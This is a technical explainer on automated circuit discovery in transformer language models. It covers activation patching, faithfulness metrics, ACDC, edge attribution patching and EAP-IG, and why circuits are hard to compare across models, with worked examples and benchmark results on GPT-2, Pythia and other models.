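# Rerunning automated circuit discovery on a second language model and comparing the circuits

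## Circuits, patching and the question a second run asks

Automated circuit discovery is a set of methods for finding the parts of a neural network that carry out a particular task. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The result is a circuit, a small portion of the model that can do the task nearly as well as the whole model. Researchers found the first circuits by hand, one model at a time. Software now does much of the searching, which makes it practical to find a circuit in one model (the source), repeat the search on another (the target) and check whether both do the task in the same way. This comparison is difficult because the parts of one model have no given counterparts in the other.

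### A transformer as a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how likely it is to come next. Inside a transformer, each token of the prompt has a running vector called the residual stream. The stream begins as an embedding, a learned vector for that token, and each layer updates it. A layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token's stream to another's, and one MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each token's stream separately. The heads and the MLP block compute their outputs from the stream and add them back to it. A final matrix turns the last token's stream into logits.

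*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that components only add to the residual stream, so its content at any depth is the embedding plus the output of every earlier layer. A head in layer 9 therefore receives the output of a head in layer 2, mixed with everything else in the stream. Whether it uses that output depends on its weights. Each head reads from and writes to a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so two components can share the stream without affecting each other.

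This gives the model's computational graph, whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLP blocks, the input and the output. An edge runs from one node to another wherever the output of the first forms part of the input of the second, so each node has an edge to nearly every node after it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers of 12 heads. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that it has 32,491 edges. The number is so large partly because each head's three inputs are counted separately: the query and the key, which together determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what information it carries. For example, head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero) comes after the input and 13 components in each of nine layers. Each of these 118 nodes has three edges to it, which makes 354 edges.

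A circuit is a subgraph that runs from input to output, keeps a small share of the edges and still reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) treat the graph's level of detail as a choice the researcher makes before the search. The nodes can be attention heads and MLP blocks, but they could equally be single neurons or components split by token position.

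### A task, its prompts and its metric

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper traced a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task.

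A circuit search needs a corrupted partner for each clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour. The partner keeps the sentence structure but removes or reverses whatever determines the answer. Researchers have built the IOI partners in different ways. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones. Hanna and colleagues changed only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that the correct answer becomes "John".

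The task also needs a metric, a number for how strongly the model shows the behaviour. For IOI this is normally the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. Some tasks have many right answers. For example, any number from 42 to 99 can follow "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". Researchers then use a probability difference, the total probability of the valid answers minus that of the invalid ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead measures how far the altered model's distribution over next tokens has moved from the intact model's, regardless of which answers are right. It works for any task, but in IOI it also counts changes that have nothing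 to do with the names.

### Patching one edge

Activation patching measures what a single connection contributes. For example, an experimenter might test the edge from a head in layer 8 to head 9.9, one of the heads that copy a name to the output. The experimenter first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the layer 8 head's output, z'. The experimenter then runs the model on the clean prompt, where the same head outputs z, but subtracts z from head 9.9's input and adds z'. Every other component still receives z. The rest of the run proceeds as usual, with later components receiving the altered output of head 9.9. If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 2.9, say, the edge was carrying something the task needs. If it stays at 3.5, the edge probably was not, at least for this pair of prompts.

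Patching a whole node swaps z for z' everywhere at once, so the change affects every later component. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, warn of unintended side effects along all those pathways. Edge patching avoids this but requires many more tests. One forward pass per edge is tolerable for GPT-2 small but soon becomes impractical for larger models, so researchers use search algorithms. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works through the graph removing edges one at a time, while edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once.

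### Faithfulness, and what ablation removes

Testing a finished circuit uses the same operation in bulk. The model runs on the clean prompt, and every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted run, so information about the clean names can travel only through the circuit. Let m be the metric under this treatment, b the metric of the intact model on clean prompts, and b' its metric on corrupted prompts. The normalised faithfulness that Hanna and colleagues use is

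(m - b') / (b - b')

A circuit has a faithfulness of 1 if it does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the corrupted model. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4, the corrupted prompts give 0, and the circuit alone reaches 3. Its faithfulness is then 3/4, or 0.75. With corrupted prompts that flip the answer, b' might be -4, and a circuit that still reached 3 would score 7/8, or 0.875. The score therefore depends on the corrupted prompts as well as the circuit. It can also exceed 1. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small lower the logit difference, so a circuit that leaves them out may have a higher logit difference than the intact model.

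Replacing an activation with another value is called ablation, and the value from a corrupted prompt is one of several possible replacements. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which removes everything it contributed, including any constant amount that later components relied on. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, so they used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. Averaging over sentences with random names preserves the information that a head is outputting a name but removes which name it is. Patching from a single corrupted prompt is narrower still, because it removes only what differs between the two prompts.

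These choices affect the result. Miller and colleagues compared the methods used in seven earlier studies and found no two alike. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the experimenter's method as well as the circuit. No one kind of ablation is best in every case, either. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two toy transformers with known algorithms. It did poorly when activations were replaced with values from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuit perfectly when they were replaced with zeros. Some findings hold when the method changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation in their main experiments and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the work with mean ablation.

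### Why addresses do not carry over

A search in effect returns a list of addresses, such as 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, with the edges between them. A second search on another model returns another list, but the number of entries the two lists share means nothing if the models were trained separately.

The output of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the order of the heads does not matter. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, state that a layer computes exactly the same function under any reordering of its heads, provided each head's four weight matrices move together. Twelve heads allow about 479 million orderings, and the random numbers at the start of training determine which one a model ends up with. Head 6 of a layer in one model therefore has no special relation to head 6 in another.

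The two models also rarely have the same number of layers and heads. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted 528 heads and MLP blocks in Meta's 1B Llama-3 model and 700 in the 3B model. The smaller model has 16 layers of 32 heads and the larger has 28 layers of 24, so head 30 of any layer in the smaller model has no counterpart in the larger. Layer 9 is past the middle of the smaller model but only about a third of the way through the larger.

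Matching heads between two models is difficult even when the models have the same architecture. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models repeatedly from different random seeds, up to 50 times per design. For each head in one copy, they searched the same layer of another copy for the head with the most similar attention pattern. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of these best matches was 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. When they searched all layers, most matches still came from a similar depth, though the best match for a middle-layer head was often in a neighbouring layer. Depth is therefore some guide to finding a head's counterpart, but head number is not. The similarity figures probably overstate how well the heads correspond, because two heads can have the same best match and an attention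 pattern shows which positions a head attends to but not what it outputs.

Head numbering persists within a single training run, so the same address at two checkpoints refers to the same head, but a function can still move from one head to another. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia-160M, one of a family of models with saved checkpoints from throughout training, and found that head 4.6 began copying names to the output after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance held steady. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), a study of subject–verb agreement in several languages, avoids comparing head coordinates across checkpoints or architectures.

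Renumbering the heads may not solve all this, because a head in one model may not have exactly one partner in the other. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that a head can be split exactly in two. Both copies attend to the same tokens, but one writes a fraction α of the original output and the other writes 1 - α, so the sum is unchanged. If α is one half, a search that discards every edge below a fixed effect size could discard both copies where it would have kept the original.

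Trained models seem to contain looser versions of this. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for the attention layers out of thousands of simpler units and found that about a quarter of the units drew on several original heads. One unit in Pythia-160M, which predicts "you" when a phrase repeats, is split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7. The estimate depends on how well the substitute matches the original layers, but it is consistent with what others have seen in the original heads. A single head can also combine jobs. For example, one head that continues sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" also handles acronyms. GPT-2 small has backup heads that copy the name only when the experimenter knocks out the usual ones, so more heads may be able to do a job than an ordinary run reveals.

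### Three questions about the target model

Since components can't be matched by their addresses, asking whether two models have the same circuit means asking several questions, which can have different answers. One is whether the target model has a faithful circuit of similar size. Answering it takes only a faithfulness score and a count of what the circuit keeps, with no matching between models. A yes is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because two circuits could each keep 2% of the edges and score 0.85 but work quite differently. Across the Pythia models, Tigges and colleagues found correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size, depending on the task, so the circuit's share of the model matters as well as its number of nodes.

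To tell whether two circuits use the same kinds of parts, the researcher has to establish what each component does, regardless of its location in the model. The evidence on IOI is mixed. Tigges and colleagues found heads that copy names and heads that steer attention away from the repeated name in every Pythia model they analysed from 160M to 2.8B parameters. Heads that directly detect a repeated name were missing from the smallest circuit but present in the others. All of these models share a design and training data. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models of about a billion parameters across architectures and found that even the type of attention pattern carrying the causal signal differed.

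Two circuits can contain the same kinds of heads but route information between them differently. Detecting this requires comparing edges or patching along particular paths, because a list of nodes doesn't show the connections. For each step of the IOI circuit, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating everything that could feed that step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. This supports a common layout within Pythia, though other components still have considerable influence. The same kind of head can also have different effects in different models. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of words that have already appeared. In GPT-2 small they hurt performance by lowering the score of the right answer, "Mary", while in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong answer,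 "John".

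## ACDC: removing edges one at a time

ACDC, the method of Conmy and colleagues, finds circuits with the same operation used to score a known circuit's faithfulness. It corrupts edges one at a time and leaves each edge corrupted if doing so hardly changes the model's output.

### The algorithm

The search needs a computational graph G, a set of clean prompts with corrupted partners, and a threshold τ. Let H be the part of the graph that remains at any moment. ACDC runs H in the same way as a finished circuit, with corrupted values on every missing edge. D(H) is the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and H's, averaged over the prompts. At the start H is the whole graph, so D(H) is 0. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

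1. Sort the nodes from output to input, so that each node comes after all the nodes it feeds.
2. Take the first node, v, and pick one of its parents, w, meaning a node with an edge into v.
3. Delete the edge from w to v temporarily, which gives a smaller graph H', and compute D(H').
4. If D(H') - D(H) is less than τ, make the deletion permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
5. Repeat for v's other parents, then move to the next node, and stop after the last one.

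On IOI, for example, ACDC first tests the edges into the output node. If only the edges from heads 9.9 and 10.0 survive, the search in effect continues with the edges into those two heads. A head that has lost all its outgoing edges can no longer affect the output, so deleting its incoming edges changes nothing and ACDC removes them all.

The threshold τ limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. At a τ of 0.001, ten thousand deletions that each add 0.0001 would all pass, yet together they would add 1. A finished circuit therefore needs its own faithfulness test. ACDC also always removes an edge if deleting it brings the output closer to the intact model's.

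Later descriptions of ACDC differ on the rule for removing edges. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes ACDC as deleting an edge when the absolute change in a task metric is below τ. Conmy and colleagues tried a rule of this form on IOI and found it much less effective than KL divergence. Two papers that report using ACDC may therefore have run somewhat different searches.

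### How well it recovered known circuits

Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC mainly by whether it could rediscover circuits that people had traced by hand. Their best-known result is for Greater-Than, the task of giving a later year for the end of a war. ACDC selected 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and they covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. But that circuit has 262 edges in the form the paper used, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them. This run used the probability difference as its metric rather than the KL divergence that the paper generally recommends.

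On IOI, a run with τ at 0.0575 returned nine heads, all of them among the 26 in the manual circuit. It missed heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the score of the right name. A run with τ at 0.00398 found them, but its 443-edge circuit also included heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that the manual study had not reported. It is hard to say whether these are mistakes, because the manual circuit is imperfect, reaching a logit difference of 3.24 on prompts where the whole model reaches 4.11.

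Each ACDC run uses one threshold and so gives only one trade-off between missing edges and including wrong ones. The paper reports runs at many thresholds and plots the share of the manual circuit's edges that ACDC found against the share of other edges that it wrongly included. This plot is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for random guessing.

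The paper compared ACDC with two older methods that it had adapted to the task. Subnetwork Probing trains a mask over the model's components, rewarding masks that preserve the output and leave few components switched on. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components using gradients and keeps the top few. With KL divergence and corrupted prompts, ACDC did best on all three language tasks. On IOI it scored 0.87, against 0.82 for Subnetwork Probing and 0.79 for HISP. The lead depended on those settings, as ACDC's own scores show:

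| Task | KL divergence, corrupted prompts | Task metric, corrupted prompts | KL divergence, zero ablation | Task metric, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Compiled: proportion | – | 0.68 | – | 1.00 |
| Compiled: reverse | – | 0.20 | – | 1.00 |

Docstring is the task of predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, in a small four-layer model. The last two rows are the toy transformers with known algorithms, which a tool called Tracr compiled from short programs. One program computes what proportion of a list so far is "x", and the other reverses a list. With corrupted inputs, ACDC did worse than guessing on the list-reversing model. One difficulty is that a corrupted list has the same positions as the clean one, so a component that reads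 only positions gives the same output on both, and patching it has no effect. The researchers randomised the position information in the corrupted inputs, but that was not enough. Zero ablation worked here but made the IOI results much worse.

In another check, which did not rely on manual circuits, the researchers shuffled a trained model's weights so that it could no longer do the task, which should leave no circuit to find. Subnetwork Probing and HISP could still partly fit the original behaviour in some settings. ACDC seemed less prone to this, which is some evidence that it finds structure the model has learned.

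### Two edges, either of which is enough

ACDC's order of visits matters whenever a model has more than one way to produce the same output. Suppose two edges, a and b, feed an output node that computes

1 - (1 - a)(1 - b)

Each edge carries 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is 1 if either edge carries 1, and we can treat it as the probability of the right answer.

If ACDC visits a first, it sets a to 0 and leaves b at 1. The output is still 1 - (1 - 0)(1 - 1) = 1, so the divergence does not rise and ACDC deletes a permanently. It then sets b to 0 as well, and the output becomes 1 - (1 - 0)(1 - 0) = 0. The probability of the right answer has dropped from 1 to 0, which makes the KL divergence infinite. ACDC therefore keeps b whatever the threshold, and the finished circuit is {b}.

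If ACDC visits b first, the same steps delete b and keep a, and the circuit is {a}. Both circuits have a faithfulness of 1, but they share no edges, even though the model and its function were the same in both runs. Their Jaccard similarity (the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the circuits) is therefore 0/2, or 0.

Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the correct output. ACDC recovered only one of the heads, and HISP recovered neither.

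Trained models show the same effect in a less extreme form. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC repeatedly on IOI in GPT-2 with τ fixed at 0.00398, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average and got about 91% of prompts right. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run, only 174 appeared in every run. With zero ablation, the circuits were larger and varied more. Of the 6,951 edges that appeared in at least one run, 302 appeared in every run.

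This is a serious problem for a comparison between models. Head numbers are arbitrary, so changing the order of visits within a layer is equivalent to running ACDC on a copy of the model with its heads renumbered. ACDC can therefore find noticeably different circuits in two copies that compute exactly the same function, even after the researcher has matched every head correctly. No order is obviously right, either. Conmy and colleagues normally went from higher-numbered heads to lower ones, but got better results on one task by going the other way.

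Some newer searches are meant to reduce the dependence on order. *LAWFUL* (2026) searches over components in eight random deletion orders and keeps the smallest circuit. This may remove some unnecessary parts, but in the two-edge example both orders leave one edge, so neither circuit is smaller. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a greedy search that goes through the graph repeatedly until it can delete nothing more. ACDC makes a single pass, so it can keep an edge that a later deletion makes unnecessary. Further passes would remove such an edge, but they wouldn't help with {a} and {b}, since neither can lose its only edge. Running several orders on both models at least shows how much variation to expect when the mechanism hasn't changed.

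### The same threshold on a different model

The source model's τ may not suit the target, because the KL divergence depends on how confident a model is. With the same τ, ACDC can keep an edge in one model and remove it in the other, even if the edge has the same function in both.

Suppose deleting an edge lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 0.5 in each model, and ignore all other words. If the source gives "Mary" a probability of 0.99, the deletion reduces it to about 0.984, and the KL divergence is about 0.0015. If the target starts at 0.70, the probability falls to about 0.59 and the divergence is about 0.028, nearly 20 times as large. With τ at 0.01, ACDC deletes the edge in the source and keeps it in the target. The target's circuit would be larger even though the edge has the same effect on the logit difference in both models.

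In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) chose a separate threshold for each of five Pythia models on a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They tried 11 values between 0.01 and 0.000001, and chose from those that no other value beat on both circuit size and divergence. They ended up with the same value, 0.00158, for the 70M and 1B models. At that threshold, ACDC kept 32.9% of the edges in the 70M model, with a divergence of 0.24, and 9.4% in the 1B model, with a divergence of 0.48. The circuits therefore differed in both size and faithfulness even though the threshold was the same. Some of the difference in size comes from the full graphs, which have 1,324 and 10,009 edges respectively.

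Small changes in τ can also change the size of the circuit considerably. Neighbouring values in their search differed by a factor of about 2.5, and moving from one to the next changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three. A researcher who reports one circuit per model at one threshold could easily mistake this effect of τ for a difference between the models.

The metric also affects which parts the search can find. With logit difference as the metric, ACDC never recovered the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's score, because deleting them improves the metric. Conmy and colleagues found small IOI circuits with logit differences above 15, several times that of the full model. Because copy-suppression heads hurt IOI performance in GPT-2 small but help it in Pythia, a search that used logit difference on both models could leave these heads out of one circuit and include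 them in the other. The circuits would then appear to contain different parts, when the actual difference is in the effect those parts have.

The software can also cause differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the original ACDC code broke down on Pythia models, so they used the implementation in the AutoCircuit library instead. It is therefore worth rerunning the source model in the same software as the target before comparing the two.

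### Cost, and what researchers have done about it

The compute ACDC needs grows in proportion to the number of edges, according to *SafeSeek* (2026). The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so doubling the heads and MLP blocks means about four times as many tests. Each test is also slower if the model is larger.

ACDC's running time depends heavily on the level of detail. Conmy and colleagues completed one IOI run on GPT-2 small in eight minutes by treating each head's query, key and value inputs as a single input. Runs that separated them and kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. In *Query Circuits* (2025), ACDC took about five hours to find a circuit for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, which has about 774 million parameters, while gradient-based methods took less than ten seconds.

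Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, sped up each test by keeping the head under test in 32-bit precision and running the other heads in 8-bit. This cut an IOI run on GPT-2 small from 99 minutes to 21 and reduced the area under the ROC curve only from 0.98 to 0.96. Putting everything in 8-bit reduced it to 0.53, close to guessing, because rounding wiped out the small differences that ACDC has to measure. They ran the method on models as large as GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, but ordinary ACDC was too computationally demanding for them to run on the larger GPT-2 models for comparison.

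Researchers still use ACDC at about this scale. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it on Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, in a study of 75 circuits that took about 736 GPU-hours. They chose it over faster gradient-based scores because its circuits preserved much more of the model's accuracy at the same circuit size. These models are still very small by current standards, and a full edge-by-edge search of a frontier model is not practical.

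Another remedy is to shorten the list of edges before running ACDC. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed first using EAP, which needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, to discard the edges with the smallest estimated effects. ACDC then runs on the remaining edges and measures the effects that EAP only approximated. If 5% of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small remain, ACDC has about 1,600 to test. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) also combines attribution with a slower pruning method.

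Syed and colleagues found that the combination matched the manual circuit better than EAP alone. They tested this only on the Docstring task, in a four-layer model, so the result is weak evidence of how well the procedure would work on a larger model. The two stages may also need different metrics. KL divergence suits ACDC but not EAP, because it is at its minimum when the model is intact, so every gradient is zero there. EAP therefore needs a metric such as the logit difference.

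When EAP runs first, ACDC cannot restore an edge that EAP has discarded, and EAP is especially likely to discard redundant edges. In the two-edge example, the gradient of the output with respect to a is 1 - b, which is 0 when b is 1. Likewise, the gradient with respect to b is 0 when a is 1. EAP therefore gives both edges a score of 0 and discards them, whereas ACDC alone would have kept one.

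## Edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradients variants

EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, which ACDC measures by rerunning the model. These estimates can be badly wrong, and most later methods try to make them more accurate while staying nearly as fast.

### Three passes for every edge

Let u and v be two nodes joined by an edge. Node u outputs the vector z_u on the clean prompt and z'_u on the corrupted prompt, so patching the edge adds z'_u - z_u to v's input. Let L be a loss, a number that is lower when the model does the task better. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues use the logit difference multiplied by -1. If the change to v's input is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the loss after patching:

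L(patched) ≈ L(clean) + (z'_u - z_u) · ∇_v L

The gradient ∇_v L measures how fast the loss changes with each coordinate of v's input, evaluated on the clean run. The second term on the right is the edge's EAP score. Suppose z_u is (2, 1), z'_u is (0, 1) and the gradient is (-0.3, 0.8). The score is (-2)(-0.3) + (0)(0.8) = 0.6, so EAP predicts that corrupting the edge will reduce the logit difference by 0.6.

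EAP needs so few passes because the edges share these vectors. A node's output is the same whichever edge carries it. A node's input is a plain sum, so its gradient is the same for every edge that enters it. GPT-2 small has 157 nodes that send an output and 445 places that receive one, counting three for each head. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every z'_u, and one on the clean prompt gives every z_u. A backward pass then gives all 445 gradients. The 32,491 scores are products of vectors already in memory. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of prompts and average the scores.

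Syed and colleagues found that EAP matched the manual circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the Docstring task, they compared EAP's scores with the effects of patching edges one by one. The scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice too large. For one of the edges that EAP estimated worst, they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope, as EAP does, overestimated the change.

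### When the gradient is zero

An overestimated score can add an unnecessary edge to the circuit. EAP can also leave out an important edge by scoring it near 0, which happens when the output has levelled off at its clean value. Suppose an edge carries a value a, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the task metric is 2a when a is below 0.5 and 1 when a is higher. Corrupting the edge reduces the metric from 1 to 0, but EAP gives the edge a score of 0 because the curve is flat at a = 1.

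Both gradients are also 0 in the two-edge example from the section on ACDC, where the output is 1 - (1 - a)(1 - b) and either edge is enough. EAP's estimates are correct here, because corrupting either edge alone leaves the output at 1. Exact patching of single edges would therefore miss both edges too. ACDC finds one of them only because a is still corrupted when it tests b.

EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, handles both cases by averaging the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and the clean prompt. Let x and x' be the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and m the number of blends. The score is

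(z'_u - z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(x' + (k/m)(x - x')), summed over k = 1, ..., m

Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so the blends are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. If a increases linearly with the clean percentage, the slopes in the levelled-off example are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

In the two-edge example, let a and b both rise from 0 to 1 in step with the blend. The gradient of the output with respect to a is 1 - b, which takes the values 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, for an average of 0.4. By symmetry b also gets 0.4, so the search finds both edges. With more steps each score approaches 0.5, the exact integral of 1 - t from 0 to 1. The two exact scores add up to 1, the drop in output when both edges are corrupted. EAP-IG therefore divides the joint effect between the two edges, regardless of the order in which it considers them. In a real model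 the scores need not add up exactly to the joint effect, because activations deep in the network don't move in a straight line as the embeddings change.

In this example, ACDC returns one edge and EAP-IG returns two. A researcher who used ACDC on one model and EAP-IG on the other could find different circuits even if the models were identical.

Averaging also makes KL divergence usable, even though its gradient is 0 on the clean prompt. The model's predictions on a blended prompt differ from those on the clean prompt, so the gradient there is generally not 0. Only the first four of the five blends contribute to a score based on KL divergence, because the last is the clean prompt itself.

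### Blending inputs or blending activations

Researchers use the name EAP-IG for two procedures. The one described above blends the input embeddings and computes every later activation from that blend. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, however deep the model is. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, timed it at 4.9 seconds for 100 examples on GPT-2 small, compared with 1.6 seconds for EAP.

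The other procedure blends the nodes' outputs directly, so the activations being tested do move in a straight line. It has to work through the model in stages, and the number of gradient computations grows with depth. At five steps per layer, a 12-layer model would need 60 and a 32-layer model 160. Hanna and colleagues found that this procedure performed about as well as blending the inputs.

The input-blending form of EAP-IG, which takes less compute than the activation version, has become the usual choice. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, recommends EAP-IG by default and lists the activation version among its research methods. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) also blends inputs, in five steps, to extract its circuits. CircuitKIT also offers EAP-GP, a variant for cases where the straight path passes through flat regions. EAP-GP takes about twice as much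 compute as EAP-IG for the same number of steps.

### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to turn scores into a circuit is to keep the n edges with the largest absolute scores. A greedy search instead starts from the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues found that the greedy search gave more faithful circuits.

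Either method can include edges out of a node but none into it. Suppose the circuit includes an edge from head 8.6 to head 9.9 but no edge into head 8.6. All of head 8.6's inputs are then corrupted, so it outputs the same corrupted value as it would outside the circuit. Hanna and colleagues prune such nodes, along with any that have no outgoing edges, and then check again, because removing one node can leave another without incoming or outgoing edges. The finished circuit may therefore have far fewer than n edges.

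Ranking edges by absolute score keeps those that hurt performance as well as those that help. Ranking by signed score gives circuits that do better on the task, but it leaves out parts such as the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit. Absolute scores are therefore better for comparing mechanisms.

### Faithfulness on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching of each edge on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They looked for circuits that kept 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

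The gap in faithfulness between EAP and EAP-IG was widest on subject–verb agreement and on naming the category a word belongs to, such as "gems" for "diamonds". On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until it selected 1,000 edges. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges, so pruning removed every edge from its 100- and 200-edge circuits. Unlike the other methods, EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the task depends on. On the category task, EAP-IG with KL divergence was fully faithful at 2,000 edges, while EAP's faithfulness was only about half that. EAP-IG's lead was smaller on naming a capital's country (0.2 or more) and on Greater-Than (about 0.1 for small circuits).

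With logit difference as the metric, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 on IOI, while exact patching soon passed 0.8. This gap did not appear when the metric was KL divergence. A low faithfulness score on IOI can therefore result from the choice of metric, even when the model has a compact circuit.

The reason EAP-IG does better is unclear. Its scores correlated more strongly with exact patching, above 0.8 on every task, but its total error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, and EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the true ranking. Hanna and colleagues argue that EAP-IG does better because it gets the most important edges right, since its top 50 or so agreed better with exact patching. The two-edge example suggests another explanation, that EAP-IG can credit edges that show no effect when patched alone. On the category task, its circuits reached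 higher faithfulness than those from exact patching, but Hanna and colleagues warn that this may be because they missed heads that lower performance.

### The benchmark and its standings

All six tasks used one model, so the results don't show whether a method works equally well on others. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It includes a model-task pair only if the model is at least 75% accurate on that task. Researchers can submit a score for every edge, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits that keep between 0.1% and 50% of the graph.

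The benchmark summarises the resulting curve of faithfulness against size in two ways. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. If circuits of every size had a faithfulness of 1, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0. If they all had a faithfulness of 2, CPR would be 2 and CMD would be 1. CPR therefore rewards circuits that outperform the model, which makes CMD more useful for finding out how the model itself does the task.

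Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report scores on the benchmark's private test set. For IOI, EAP and the input form of EAP-IG scored as follows:

| Model | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.29 | 3.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
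| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.85 | 2.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

EAP-IG had the higher CPR on all 11 pairs of model and task. Its CMD was better on four pairs, worse on three and level on four. Blending activations instead of inputs gave a lower CPR on nine of the 11 pairs, so the extra computation brought little benefit.

Teams also submitted new methods to the shared task. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both forms of EAP-IG and a slower method that learns which edges to keep. This gave a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, but the team submitted results for only the two smallest models. Another team resampled the prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. Its CMD was within 0.01 of EAP-IG's on eight of nine task-model pairs, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

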